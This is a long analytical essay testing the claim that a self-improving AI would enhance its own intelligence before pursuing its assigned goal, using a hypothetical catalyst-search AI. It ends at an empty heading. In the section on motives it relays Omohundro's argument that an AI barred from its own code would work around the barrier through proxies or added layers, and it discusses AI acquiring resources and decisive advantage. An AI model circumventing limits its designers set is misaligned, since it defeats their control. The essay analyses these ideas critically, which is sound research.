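# Would a self-improving AI improve its own intelligence first?

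## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design more intelligent AI systems, which then design even better ones, and human abilities soon fall far behind. The idea goes back to at least 1959. Many arguments for it depend on the priority claim, which is that an AI able to raise its own intelligence would do so before pursuing its goal in other ways. This claim often goes unstated because it closely resembles a much weaker one, that such an AI could raise its intelligence if it tried.

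Suppose a chemical company gives an AI ten months to find a cheaper catalyst for making fertilizer, and nothing the AI finds after the deadline counts. The AI could start testing candidates on the first day. It could also put two months into making itself more intelligent and then search for eight months as a better chemist. Or it could put those two months into something else that would help, such as getting more computers or laboratory time. Anyone who holds the priority claim expects the AI to work on its own intelligence first. Nothing in the case so far shows that they are right, because we don't know how fast this AI can improve, how much a better chemist gains over a worse one at this job, or even whether the AI gets to decide.

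### From "could" to "would" to "would first"

The usual source for the idea of an intelligence explosion is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that this machine "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

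The conclusion about what would happen follows from the premise about what the machine could do only if the machine (or somebody with authority over it) uses its ability, and each later machine does too. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later rebuilt the argument as numbered premises, adds this missing condition in *The Singularity* (2010), where he expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". But this condition doesn't specify the order of events, so a machine could meet it and still design its successor last.

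Good seems to have pictured people choosing what the machine works on. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". The 1965 passage ends by saying that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes it.

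Three years before his famous statement of the argument, Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine able to design a much better one "might not wish to replace itself". His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Later versions tend to move from "could" to "would" without comment. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells Good's proposal as one about machines smart enough to make themselves smarter, and in the next sentence the machines have already done it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more explicit: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Its reason is that being smarter probably helps you achieve whatever you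 want. I think most readers would grant that, and it does support a move from "could" to "would". It gives much weaker support for "would first", since many other things also help with almost any goal, and an AI with ten months has to choose among them.

### What an AI would be changing

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. A program runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the results, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score, and repeats. Compute means the amount of calculation this takes, or the chips that do it.

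A model alone only turns an input into an output. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal in a loop, observing and acting until some condition stops it. The scaffold, which they also call the harness, is everything around the model that makes this possible, including its instructions, tools, memory and connecting code. The priority claim requires an agent that is goal-directed in a fairly demanding sense, meaning that it picks actions because it expects them to bring its goal closer. A system can run in a loop and still mostly follow habits from training, without ever comparing a plan to improve itself with a plan to start working on its goal.

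"More intelligent" needs a measure too. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure ranks all systems, and he judges intelligence by behavior alone. But Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a change to general-purpose software can help in one domain and hurt in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is better. Anyone checking the claim for a given AI therefore has to name the tests they would use to judge whether a successor is an improvement.

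With that vocabulary, it is possible to separate three things that people call self-improvement.

An AI can alter its own code or weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes the common case in AI coding, in which the weights stay frozen while the system rewrites its scaffold, the prompts, tools and other code around them. Such changes can accumulate from one task to the next, unlike revisions to a single answer. But frozen weights plausibly limit what rewriting the scaffold can achieve. Going past that limit requires changing the weights or the architecture, and the training runs for that take compute and time, which matters to an AI with a deadline.

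An AI can also build a new system, as Good originally pictured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. One program need not do all the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development that may involve AI agents, people and automated tests.

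The distinction between altering a system and replacing it is blurry. After enough rounds of rewriting, little of the original code may remain, and Yampolskiy suggests that the system is then trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives "self" no philosophical weight and uses it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that where we draw a system's boundary affects what we can learn about its abilities. If the boundary includes a company's engineers and test suites, "the AI improved itself" may be true of the company but false of the model. The word "successor" can mean either a modified original or a new system, and the difference would matter to Good's selfish machine.

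Finally, an AI can run faster or in more copies. Chalmers does not count this as a gain in intelligence if nothing else changes. Yampolskiy excludes it from recursive improvement because, he argues, a system with more memory of the same type is no better at improving itself; it would have to engineer a faster type. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that recent mathematical models also confuse such gains with gains in intelligence. Some of these models track how efficiently AI uses compute, so they describe an "efficiency explosion".

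Copies can still substitute for intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence partly by comparison with large groups of human experts, and they treat large collectives of AIs as one possible route to it. A hundred copies of the catalyst AI might well outperform one cleverer chemist. But under the priority claim, buying chips to run more copies is an alternative to self-improvement, so an AI that spent its first two months doing that would be a counterexample. Evidence that AIs would seek more computers therefore doesn't show that they would seek more intelligence first.

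Any of these changes can happen once or repeatedly. Self-improvement is recursive when each improved system helps to make the next, but some writers require more. Yampolskiy requires the system to get better at improving itself. His example of a system that fails this test is a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. It might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system has convincingly met his standard. Forethought's broader definition includes cases where people still do almost all the work. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true in Forethought's sense but false in Yampolskiy's.

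### What "first" could mean

"First" most plainly means earliest in time, so the AI would improve itself before looking for catalysts. It can also mean the largest share of effort. An AI that tested catalysts for a month, improved itself for six and then tested catalysts for another three would have put improvement first in this sense, even though it began by testing catalysts. "First" can also mean a precondition. If no system at the AI's present level could ever find the catalyst, the AI has to improve itself or fail, so it has little to decide.

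Evidence for one version of the claim is often weak evidence for another. For example, an AI may put a large share of its effort into improving itself, but only late, when the easy work on the job has run out. Yampolskiy also describes AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea of a "balance drive", which leads a self-improving system to shift resources from parts where a little more would help less to parts where it would help more. An AI that followed this principle for the whole ten months might switch back and forth between improvement and catalysts, so neither would strictly come first.

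If the priority claim is only about what the AI does first, it is too easy to satisfy, because an AI that spent an hour tidying its scaffold and then ten months working on catalysts would pass. A useful check has to specify in advance how much improvement counts.

### The argument in six assumptions

The claim is that an AI with a goal, limited time and some means of making itself or a successor more intelligent would do so first.

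1. The method is extendible: someone can easily improve the AI's way of creating intelligent systems so that it yields more intelligent ones. This is false if the method stalls near the AI's present level whatever anyone does to it.
2. More intelligence serves the goal better than rival investments do. This is false if the same effort spent on compute, money, data or allies would bring the goal closer.
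3. The gain repays the delay. This is false if the AI would achieve more in the time available by starting on the job at once.
4. Gains continue beyond the first round. This is false if a second round of similar effort adds little or nothing.
5. The successor keeps the goal. This is false if the improved system pursues something the original did not.
6. The AI is the one that chooses. This is false if people, or rules that people wrote, decide how the AI spends its time.

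Therefore the AI would raise its intelligence before pursuing its goal in other ways.

The conclusion predicts what an AI will choose, so the AI's beliefs matter as well as the facts. An AI that overestimates its rate of improvement might spend eight months improving itself and miss the deadline, even though the third assumption was false. Another might be able to improve safely but hold back because it can't tell beforehand whether its successor would keep the goal. The argument works only if the AI believes the first five assumptions strongly enough to act on them.

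The second and third assumptions are easy to confuse. Two months of self-improvement might save several times that much time later and still be a poor choice, because spending those two months acquiring computers would have saved even more. Calculating whether self-improvement makes up for the delay only compares it with starting work immediately, but an AI with several possible investments also has to compare it with the others.

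Some failures would damage the claim more than others. If gains stop after one round of self-improvement, the AI might still do that round before anything else. The priority claim would then be true, but too weak to support an intelligence explosion. If people choose what the AI works on, improvement might still come first, but that would reflect their priorities rather than the AI's. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, so an AI is already doing much of the work of AI development there. But humans still supply the goals, so the figure isn't evidence that Claude would have chosen that work itself.

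## Checking that the method can be extended

The term "extendible method" comes from Chalmers, who uses it in one step of his argument for an intelligence explosion. That step concerns what an AI's makers could do next, whereas the priority claim concerns what the AI itself could and would do. People who cite the argument to support the priority claim tend to miss this difference.

### The argument and its extension premise

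Chalmers sorts systems by comparing them with people. In his usage, "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
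- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies every premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", meaning each holds only if nothing stops the systems involved from using their abilities.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Such loose timing is fine for an argument about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, but not for the catalyst AI, which has ten months. If the AI's makers could improve their method within ten years, the method could count as extendible on this timescale and still be useless to the AI.

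The case for the extension premise has its own steps:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will have the capacity to extend that method soon after.
3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He points out that steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from this definition. If we can easily improve a method, we have the capacity to extend it, and if improving it yields more intelligent systems, extending it yields something more intelligent than the AI we started with. The argument therefore depends entirely on step 1, the claim that AI will come from an extendible method.

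On a strict reading, the definition leaves a small gap at step 3. A system can be more intelligent than an average human without being more intelligent than every human, so a method with only a little room for improvement might produce a somewhat better AI but not AI+. To close the gap, "extendible" must mean that the method can be improved enough to produce a system more intelligent than any human. The priority claim doesn't require this, since an AI could find even a modest improvement worth having.

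### Which methods extend

A method can produce human-level intelligence without offering an easy way to exceed it. Chalmers doubts that biological reproduction, the usual method, is extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce much more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change this one day. He has similar doubts about brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Once a simulation does that, making it more accurate only gives a more faithful copy of the same brain.

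He expects three other methods to be extendible, starting with direct programming, because people can improve almost every program they have written. With machine learning, he thinks researchers could probably improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. He expects the same kinds of improvement in artificial evolution, in which a program varies a population of AIs and keeps the better ones. He supports all three expectations with the general observation that new computing products soon become obsolete because better ones replace them.

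These are reasonable grounds for expecting some improvement, but they don't show how difficult it would be. The word "easily" is important in the definition, and Chalmers doesn't quantify it. When discussing whether AI will arrive at all, he also acknowledges that pioneers of all three methods made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment. That history is evidence against extendibility too, because it shows that a method can produce good early results and then be hard to improve for years.

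Even if AI first comes from a method that can't be extended, he argues, that method might soon lead to one that can. Emulated brains running on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could do AI research much faster than we can. Researchers might also modify the emulations, or learn enough from them about how brains work to design something better. This makes the extension premise harder to refute, because an opponent would have to show both that the first method can't be extended and that the resulting AI wouldn't help anybody find another.

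Chalmers doubts another possible objection, that humans are already at a limit, either because nothing much more intelligent is possible or because we can create intelligence only up to our own level. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper bound.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later ran a symposium on the paper with 26 contributions. Chalmers counts seven as wholeheartedly skeptical, of which only three engage his arguments in detail. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most direct attack on extendibility, objecting that no method can be extended without limit. The reply is that the argument needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility to get from AI to AI+, and none for the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods, rather than rely on a single method throughout.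 They might sometimes do this by "hill-leaping", which means identifying a promising design quite different from the current one and moving directly to it instead of making a series of small improvements.

This answers McDermott's objection only as it applies to the extension premise. That premise establishes little, because a method that improves once and then stalls could satisfy it, provided that the one improvement produced a system more intelligent than any human.

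The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create systems of a more powerful computational class, and so can never create AI++. Chalmers answers that intelligence is not the same as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think humans are near the top of that class in intelligence.

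A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley raised what may be a better challenge. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers calls finding the flaw in this argument an interesting exercise. One possible flaw is that we know how to train ordinary teachers, but it is far from clear that any simple extension of our methods would produce a superteacher. A defender of the original argument has to show that designing AI is different. It probably is, because engineers can rerun a training process with more compute or a different algorithm, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have.

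### Whose method it is

In step 2 above, "we" will have the capacity to extend the method. The AI is the product and has no part in this step. Its makers could build its more intelligent replacement while it was switched off.

AIs take over the design work only at the amplification premise. There Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀", which may be human or artificial. From AI₁ onward, each system creates the next. Chalmers explains their ability to do so with a separate assumption, the proportionality thesis, under which greater intelligence brings at least proportionately greater ability to design intelligent systems.

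It is therefore a further assumption that an AI has an extendible method of its own and can apply it to itself. Suppose the chemical company rents the catalyst AI from a developer. The developer has the training code, the data, the compute and staff who know how to produce a better model next year, so its method may be highly extendible. But the AI may have no access to its own weights and only enough compute to run. Even if it got the training code, it might not know how to improve that code. It can probably change the tools and instructions it works with, but the developer's record of producing better models is poor evidence of how much the AI could improve itself that way.

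The computer scientist Walsh (2016) comes close to this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He objects that arguments for a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at the task, and he quotes Chalmers's prediction that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" as an example. Part of his objection does address that prediction: he argues that progress in learning algorithms has been neither rapid nor easy, and that they often reach a level on some task that no amount of tweaking improves. But he also argues that a system which learns to understand text or prove identities need not be able to improve its own learning algorithm. This is correct, but it is an objection to the priority claim and not to the extension premise, which does not require the system to have that ability.

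Walsh's supporting evidence is now dated. He observed that people had made all the improvements to deep learning. Forethought lists several cases since then in which AI has done part of the work, including a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices (a basic operation in running these models) and experiments that improve AI systems step by step. The distinction between doing a task and improving the learner still holds despite these examples. An AI may be excellent at catalyst research and mediocre at machine learning, so a checker has to test the two separately.

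Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh a year later in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He argues that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans in every domain, including AI research, and concludes that "if it is possible to improve intelligence a superintelligent system will do so". The definition guarantees that such a system has the skill, but not that an AI at or near human level does, which is the case that matters for the start of an explosion. Yampolskiy also infers that the system will improve intelligence from the fact that it can, without discussing its goal or what else it might do with its time. He nevertheless calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six, since nobody knows whether such improvement is possible.

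Other retellings also change who uses the method, but less explicitly. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk Chalmers gave before the paper came out, describes an extendible method as what intelligence needs to improve itself. In the published argument, extendibility supports only the step to AI+, which doesn't require any AI to improve anything.

A wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, calls the idea an "extensibility argument". It begins with Chalmers's definition, which concerns whether a method can be extended, but soon treats extendibility as if it were a property of the system, with the question of whether the resulting intelligence "is also extendible". It then borrows a list of features that would make a human-level AI easy to extend, such as extra computational resources, faster communication, and the ease of copying and editing software. Several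 of these would let an AI run faster or in more copies, which Chalmers doesn't count as greater intelligence. The page ends by claiming that most advanced intelligences would want to increase their own intelligence because it helps with almost any goal. Chalmers's definition has nothing to do with what an AI wants, so it doesn't support this last claim, though a reader could easily think it does.

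Ownership also affects how well Chalmers's symposium reply to the engineer Igor Aleksander works. Aleksander argued that people could design something more intelligent than themselves only if they fully understood their own minds and had a complete theory of thinking. Chalmers answers that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by routes quite different from the human one, so their users don't need to understand their own minds. This seems right for human makers, and for an AI that can train a successor. It is less convincing for an AI that has to edit its own weights directly, because it would need to know which of several billion numbers to change.

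### From having the capacity to using it

If the AI has an extendible method of its own, whether it uses the method depends on what Chalmers calls defeaters. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. The definition assumes that a system with the capacity to do something will do it if it is sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favorable, so a defeater can be situational or motivational.

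Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of resources. Most feedback loops in nature stop because a resource such as energy runs short, but Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably be enough for many generations of AI+.

Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. Humans might decide against building AI+, or governments might ban it. Chalmers discussed this possibility with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, and the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. AI+ systems might also be disinclined to create successors, "perhaps because we design them to be so disinclined" or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors are not in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he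 finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

After hearing Chalmers speak in New York, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a post republished by the technology-ethics institute IEET, that the qualifier "absent defeaters" makes the argument empty. If a defeater is any obstacle that humans or nature could create, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless it turns out not to be. The published version of the argument is more careful, because Chalmers stipulates that a defeater is not just anything that would prevent a singularity. An upper limit on intelligence slightly above our own, for instance, would refute his argument and would not count as a defeater, because it would leave AI+ systems without the relevant capacity instead of stopping them from using it.

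Pigliucci's complaint still has some force against the priority claim. If the catalyst AI could make itself more intelligent but preferred to get on with the chemistry, and spent all ten months doing so, it would be a counterexample to that claim. Chalmers's conclusion would survive, because it holds only in the absence of defeaters, and disinclination is one of them. His argument sets motives aside, but the priority claim is largely about motives, so someone could accept all his premises and still have no reason to think that a given AI would improve itself at all, let alone first.

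Chalmers offers proponents a reply about motives, which is that a single AI+ may be enough if it greatly values creating still greater AI+, since it would go ahead whatever the others preferred. He grants that this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it and could block the path to AI++.

Even where the reply works, it helps the case for an intelligence explosion but gives little support to the priority claim. The reply needs only one unusual system, whereas the priority claim covers any AI that can improve itself, whatever its goal. The unusual system also values more intelligent AI for its own sake, while the catalyst AI would want more intelligence only if that helped it find a catalyst.

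Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and having it in bad circumstances is blurry, and that resource limits can count as either. He says this doesn't matter much for his purposes, but it matters when checking a particular AI. If a lack of compute counts as bad circumstances, then almost any competent AI has the developer's method, absent defeaters. It is more useful to say that an AI has a method only if it can get the access and compute to carry it out in the time available.

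### Running the check

To apply this to a given AI, list the processes that made it as intelligent as it is, along with any others that could still change it. Then ask the following about each one:

1. Who can run this process and alter it, counting access, compute and skill?
2. Does altering it produce a more intelligent system, on tests chosen beforehand, or only a cheaper or faster one?
3. How far does the improvement go before it stalls, and what sets the limit?
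4. Could whoever controls the process complete one round before the AI's deadline?

**Pretraining** is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. According to Forethought, AI could make pretraining more efficient, so that the next model arrives sooner, or change it so that the next model is more capable. Only a more capable model would show that the method can be extended.

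There is evidence that better pretraining produces more capable models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text held back from training, with their performance after a later stage of reinforcement learning. Lower loss went with better final performance, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99 that were strongest where the later stage used the most compute. People trained these models, so this is evidence about the makers' method.

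The AI usually fails the question about control, because pretraining takes compute and data that a developer has and a deployed model does not. It may also fail the question about time. Forethought notes that one cycle of many of these feedback loops could take months or years. If a round of pretraining took eight months, the catalyst AI would have two months left for chemistry. An AI that ran a developer's training cluster would be in a very different position, so the first thing to establish would be whether it had that access.

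**Reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, the model learns from its scores on tasks that it attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines a formula that researchers have fitted to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is performance after compute C, and R₀ is performance at the start. A is the ceiling that performance approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

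Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems before this training, its ceiling is 70%, and B is 1. At C_mid it solves 55%. With three times as much compute it solves 62.5%, and with nine times as much it solves 67%.

The formula separates two things that Chalmers mentions together. Extending the learning process means spending more compute, which moves the model along the curve toward its ceiling, A. Improving the learning algorithm can raise A itself. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), some design choices mainly affect B and C_mid, so they make training more efficient without changing A, while others raise A. In one of the paper's illustrations, a run that improves quickly at first levels off below a slower one. An AI that tried two training recipes for a week each and kept the early leader could therefore keep the recipe with the lower ceiling.

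The ceiling is also hard to predict from the early part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most projects can afford. Before that, a simpler rule also fits well, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In mathematics, forecasts from both rules were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but they varied more for coding and planning. A checker can therefore have some confidence in forecasts for doubling the compute, but much less for a hundredfold increase.

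The ceiling may also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pretraining loss predicted the ceiling in models with 20 million weights, the only size with enough data to fit the full curve. Models of that size are tiny by current standards. If the result holds for larger models, an AI that controls its own reinforcement learning but not its pretraining can improve only up to a ceiling that depends partly on someone else's work.

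An AI could control this method if it had its own weights and some spare compute. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says that success then depends on how reliable the AI's self-generated training signals are, how well differences between the training data and later tasks are handled, and how much computing repeated training takes. The catalyst AI would immediately have trouble getting reliable signals. Laboratory tests would reliably show whether a candidate works, but they are slow. The AI could grade its own chemistry much faster, but it would risk training itself to repeat its errors.

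Rewriting its own scaffold while the model stays fixed is the method a deployed AI is most likely to control. The AI needs permission to edit its prompts, tools and code, and one round might take an hour. It is unclear how far the method can be extended.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes tools as extending an agent's abilities beyond what its model can do alone. Its example is an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it check changes to a program that it couldn't check before. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes that a limit remains, which is the best result the frozen weights could reach with any scaffold the model can build. These views are compatible, just as a calculator lets you do sums you could never do in your head, although you still have to know which sums to do.

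The room below the limit seems to depend on the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites an experiment by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This beat processes that people had designed in advance when the model was strong, but lost to them when it was medium. So a method that one AI can extend may be a waste of time for another.

Nobody has measured where the limit lies, and the paper only assumes that one exists. It proposes an experiment, which its authors have not run. The experiment would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and record the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at all when it gets many tries. Someone judging the catalyst AI could do a small version of this with old catalyst problems whose answers the AI hasn't seen. They might add a chemistry database, then a simulator,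 then a tool that the AI wrote for itself. If each addition lets the AI solve problems that it had failed on every earlier try, the method can still be extended. If the additions only let it reach the same answers sooner, they may help it meet the deadline but haven't made it better at chemistry.

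## Comparing intelligence with other means to the goal

Even if the catalyst AI has a way to make itself more intelligent, and the access and compute to use it, it still needs a reason to do so. Its goal is to find a catalyst, so it would want more intelligence only as an instrumental goal, to improve its chances of success. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the standard case for expecting almost any advanced AI to have this motive. However, much of their case applies equally well to other things the AI could do with the same month, which is a problem for the priority claim.

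### Why an AI would want to improve itself

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will have certain drives, including one to improve themselves. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that cares only about chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and one action available to it is changing its own software or hardware. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning gives the robot "better performance forever", while a good chess move helps in only one game, so he expects the robot to want such changes strongly.

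The motive for self-improvement depends heavily on how long the gain will be useful. If the catalyst AI spends two months improving itself, it can use the gain for only eight months, so its motive is weaker than that of a robot that expects to play chess for centuries.

The robot also has reason to be cautious, because a change that subtly altered its goals would do permanent damage. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before they modify themselves. This self-study adds to the time that self-improvement takes.

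He doubts that people could suppress the motive. An AI without access to its own machine code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a proxy to do the new computations, or add a layer on top of its code and change that instead. But he expects this only if the modification serves the AI's goals. If the catalyst AI could make better use of its month by testing candidates, it would have no reason to spend that time getting around barriers.

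Omohundro's slides for a later talk, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), list several of the chess robot's motives. The robot's score is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. More resources mean more and better chess, more copies mean more chess, and better algorithms mean better chess, so the robot will want all of them. Omohundro doesn't rank them, and the ranking depends on the details. Say the robot can beat ten opponents rated 1,500, for a score of 15,000. A copy that beats ten more opponents at that rating would raise the total to 30,000, while an algorithm good enough to beat ten opponents rated 1,800 would raise it only to 18,000, so this robot should copy itself first. If its goal were to beat the world champion once, a copy would be almost useless and the better algorithm would matter far more.

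Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their goals. The arguments require only that a system act as if it had goals, and Salib (2026) makes the same point about his own use of such words in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The tax return example also illustrates that an action can serve many goals without coming first, since most people fill out their returns eventually but few do it before anything else.

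### Bostrom's conditions

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (goals it has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. He argues for cognitive enhancement on the grounds that more rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its final goal.

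Bostrom spends more space on the exceptions. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Enhancement may also take more time, effort, storage or processing than it is worth. Some improvements never affect what the agent does. For example, a clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but a person who never bets loses little by leaving those beliefs alone. An agent might even have a goal of not knowing certain facts. Bostrom also cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

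Several of these exceptions could apply to the catalyst AI. It can ask the company's chemists. If the search consists mainly of running a long list of routine tests, extra intelligence might barely change which tests the AI runs.

Bostrom also describes a special case in which enhancement is extremely valuable, where the agent has "fairly unbounded" goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth, and the use of whatever resources in space it can reach, according to its preferences. An agent with modest goals would gain little from that much control, and an agent with boundless goals might be unable to gain it if another became superintelligent first.

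The priority claim is most plausible for an AI in this situation, but very few AIs could be in it. Only one system can be the first superintelligence, although several might reasonably think they had a chance. Even for them, the fastest way could be to acquire more computers than their competitors. The catalyst AI has one job and a deadline, and is nowhere near becoming the first superintelligence.

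### From useful to most useful

Intelligence can be useful for almost any goal without being the most useful thing to pursue right now. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds a similar gap in Bostrom's thesis, between what would be valuable for an agent to have and what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. To predict whether an AI will seek cognitive enhancement, he argues, we also need to know what the AI would have to give up, what it would risk, and what else it could do.

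Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire such things at much lower cost than we can, and so would be more willing to pursue them. He replies that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the AI's desires. The suggestion has a more basic problem when applied to an AI near human level. A training run can take months and a great deal of compute, so the costs of improvement may be high at the stage when, according to the priority claim, the AI would choose it.

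The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, goes further and argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if

P(G | X) > P(G | Y),

meaning that the agent is more likely to achieve G if it does X than if it does Y. He arrives at this by showing that fixed baselines fail. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing further about his application. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but a definition that compares every action with doing nothing can't count it, since it would be comparing doing nothing with itself.

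Saying that an action would promote a goal, without saying what the alternative is, can make a weak conclusion sound alarming. Sharadin gives the example of a man named Brett. Eating people would serve almost any goal Brett has better than eating poison would, but that is no reason to fear him. Sharadin is mainly arguing against the claim that a superintelligence would seek extreme amounts of resources. Extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than no resources, but an agent will rarely face that choice. Many goals need only moderate resources, so having extreme resources instead would not promote them any further.

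His argument also applies to intelligence. Becoming more intelligent would promote almost any goal better than doing nothing would. But for an AI to improve its intelligence first, doing so would have to promote its goal better than anything else it could do that month, which is much harder to establish. The motive would also have to be strong enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about power: an AI might want some power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it, just as a state can seek power without obliterating every competitor.

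The catalyst AI has at least these alternatives to improving itself:

- It could get money and compute. If the company has room in its budget, a good request might double the AI's chips within a week. Without a cheap way to acquire resources or to turn them into something useful, Bostrom notes, an agent may find them not worth the investment.
- It could run more copies. A search through thousands of materials is easy to divide, so each copy could take a different family. Copies help less if success depends on one difficult insight.
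- It could build better tools, such as a faster simulator. Bostrom counts an algorithm that lets a software agent think faster on the same hardware as better technology, whereas Omohundro counts it as self-improvement. Anyone checking the claim has to decide beforehand which it is.
- It could gather information. In formal models, the value of information is the difference between how well the agent can expect to do with it and without it. If old records show that 30 of the 100 candidates on the AI's list have already failed, an afternoon of reading saves 30 tests.
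- It could protect its work. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a crash will destroy all the results, a day spent on reliable backups raises the expected output by about 11%.
- It could start the job. Early tests might produce a catalyst, and they would also show the AI which abilities it lacks, so that any later self-improvement had a clearer target.

Some other means to the goal take a day or less, so a sensible AI probably wouldn't put all of them off until it had finished a long round of self-improvement.

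### Putting numbers on the comparison

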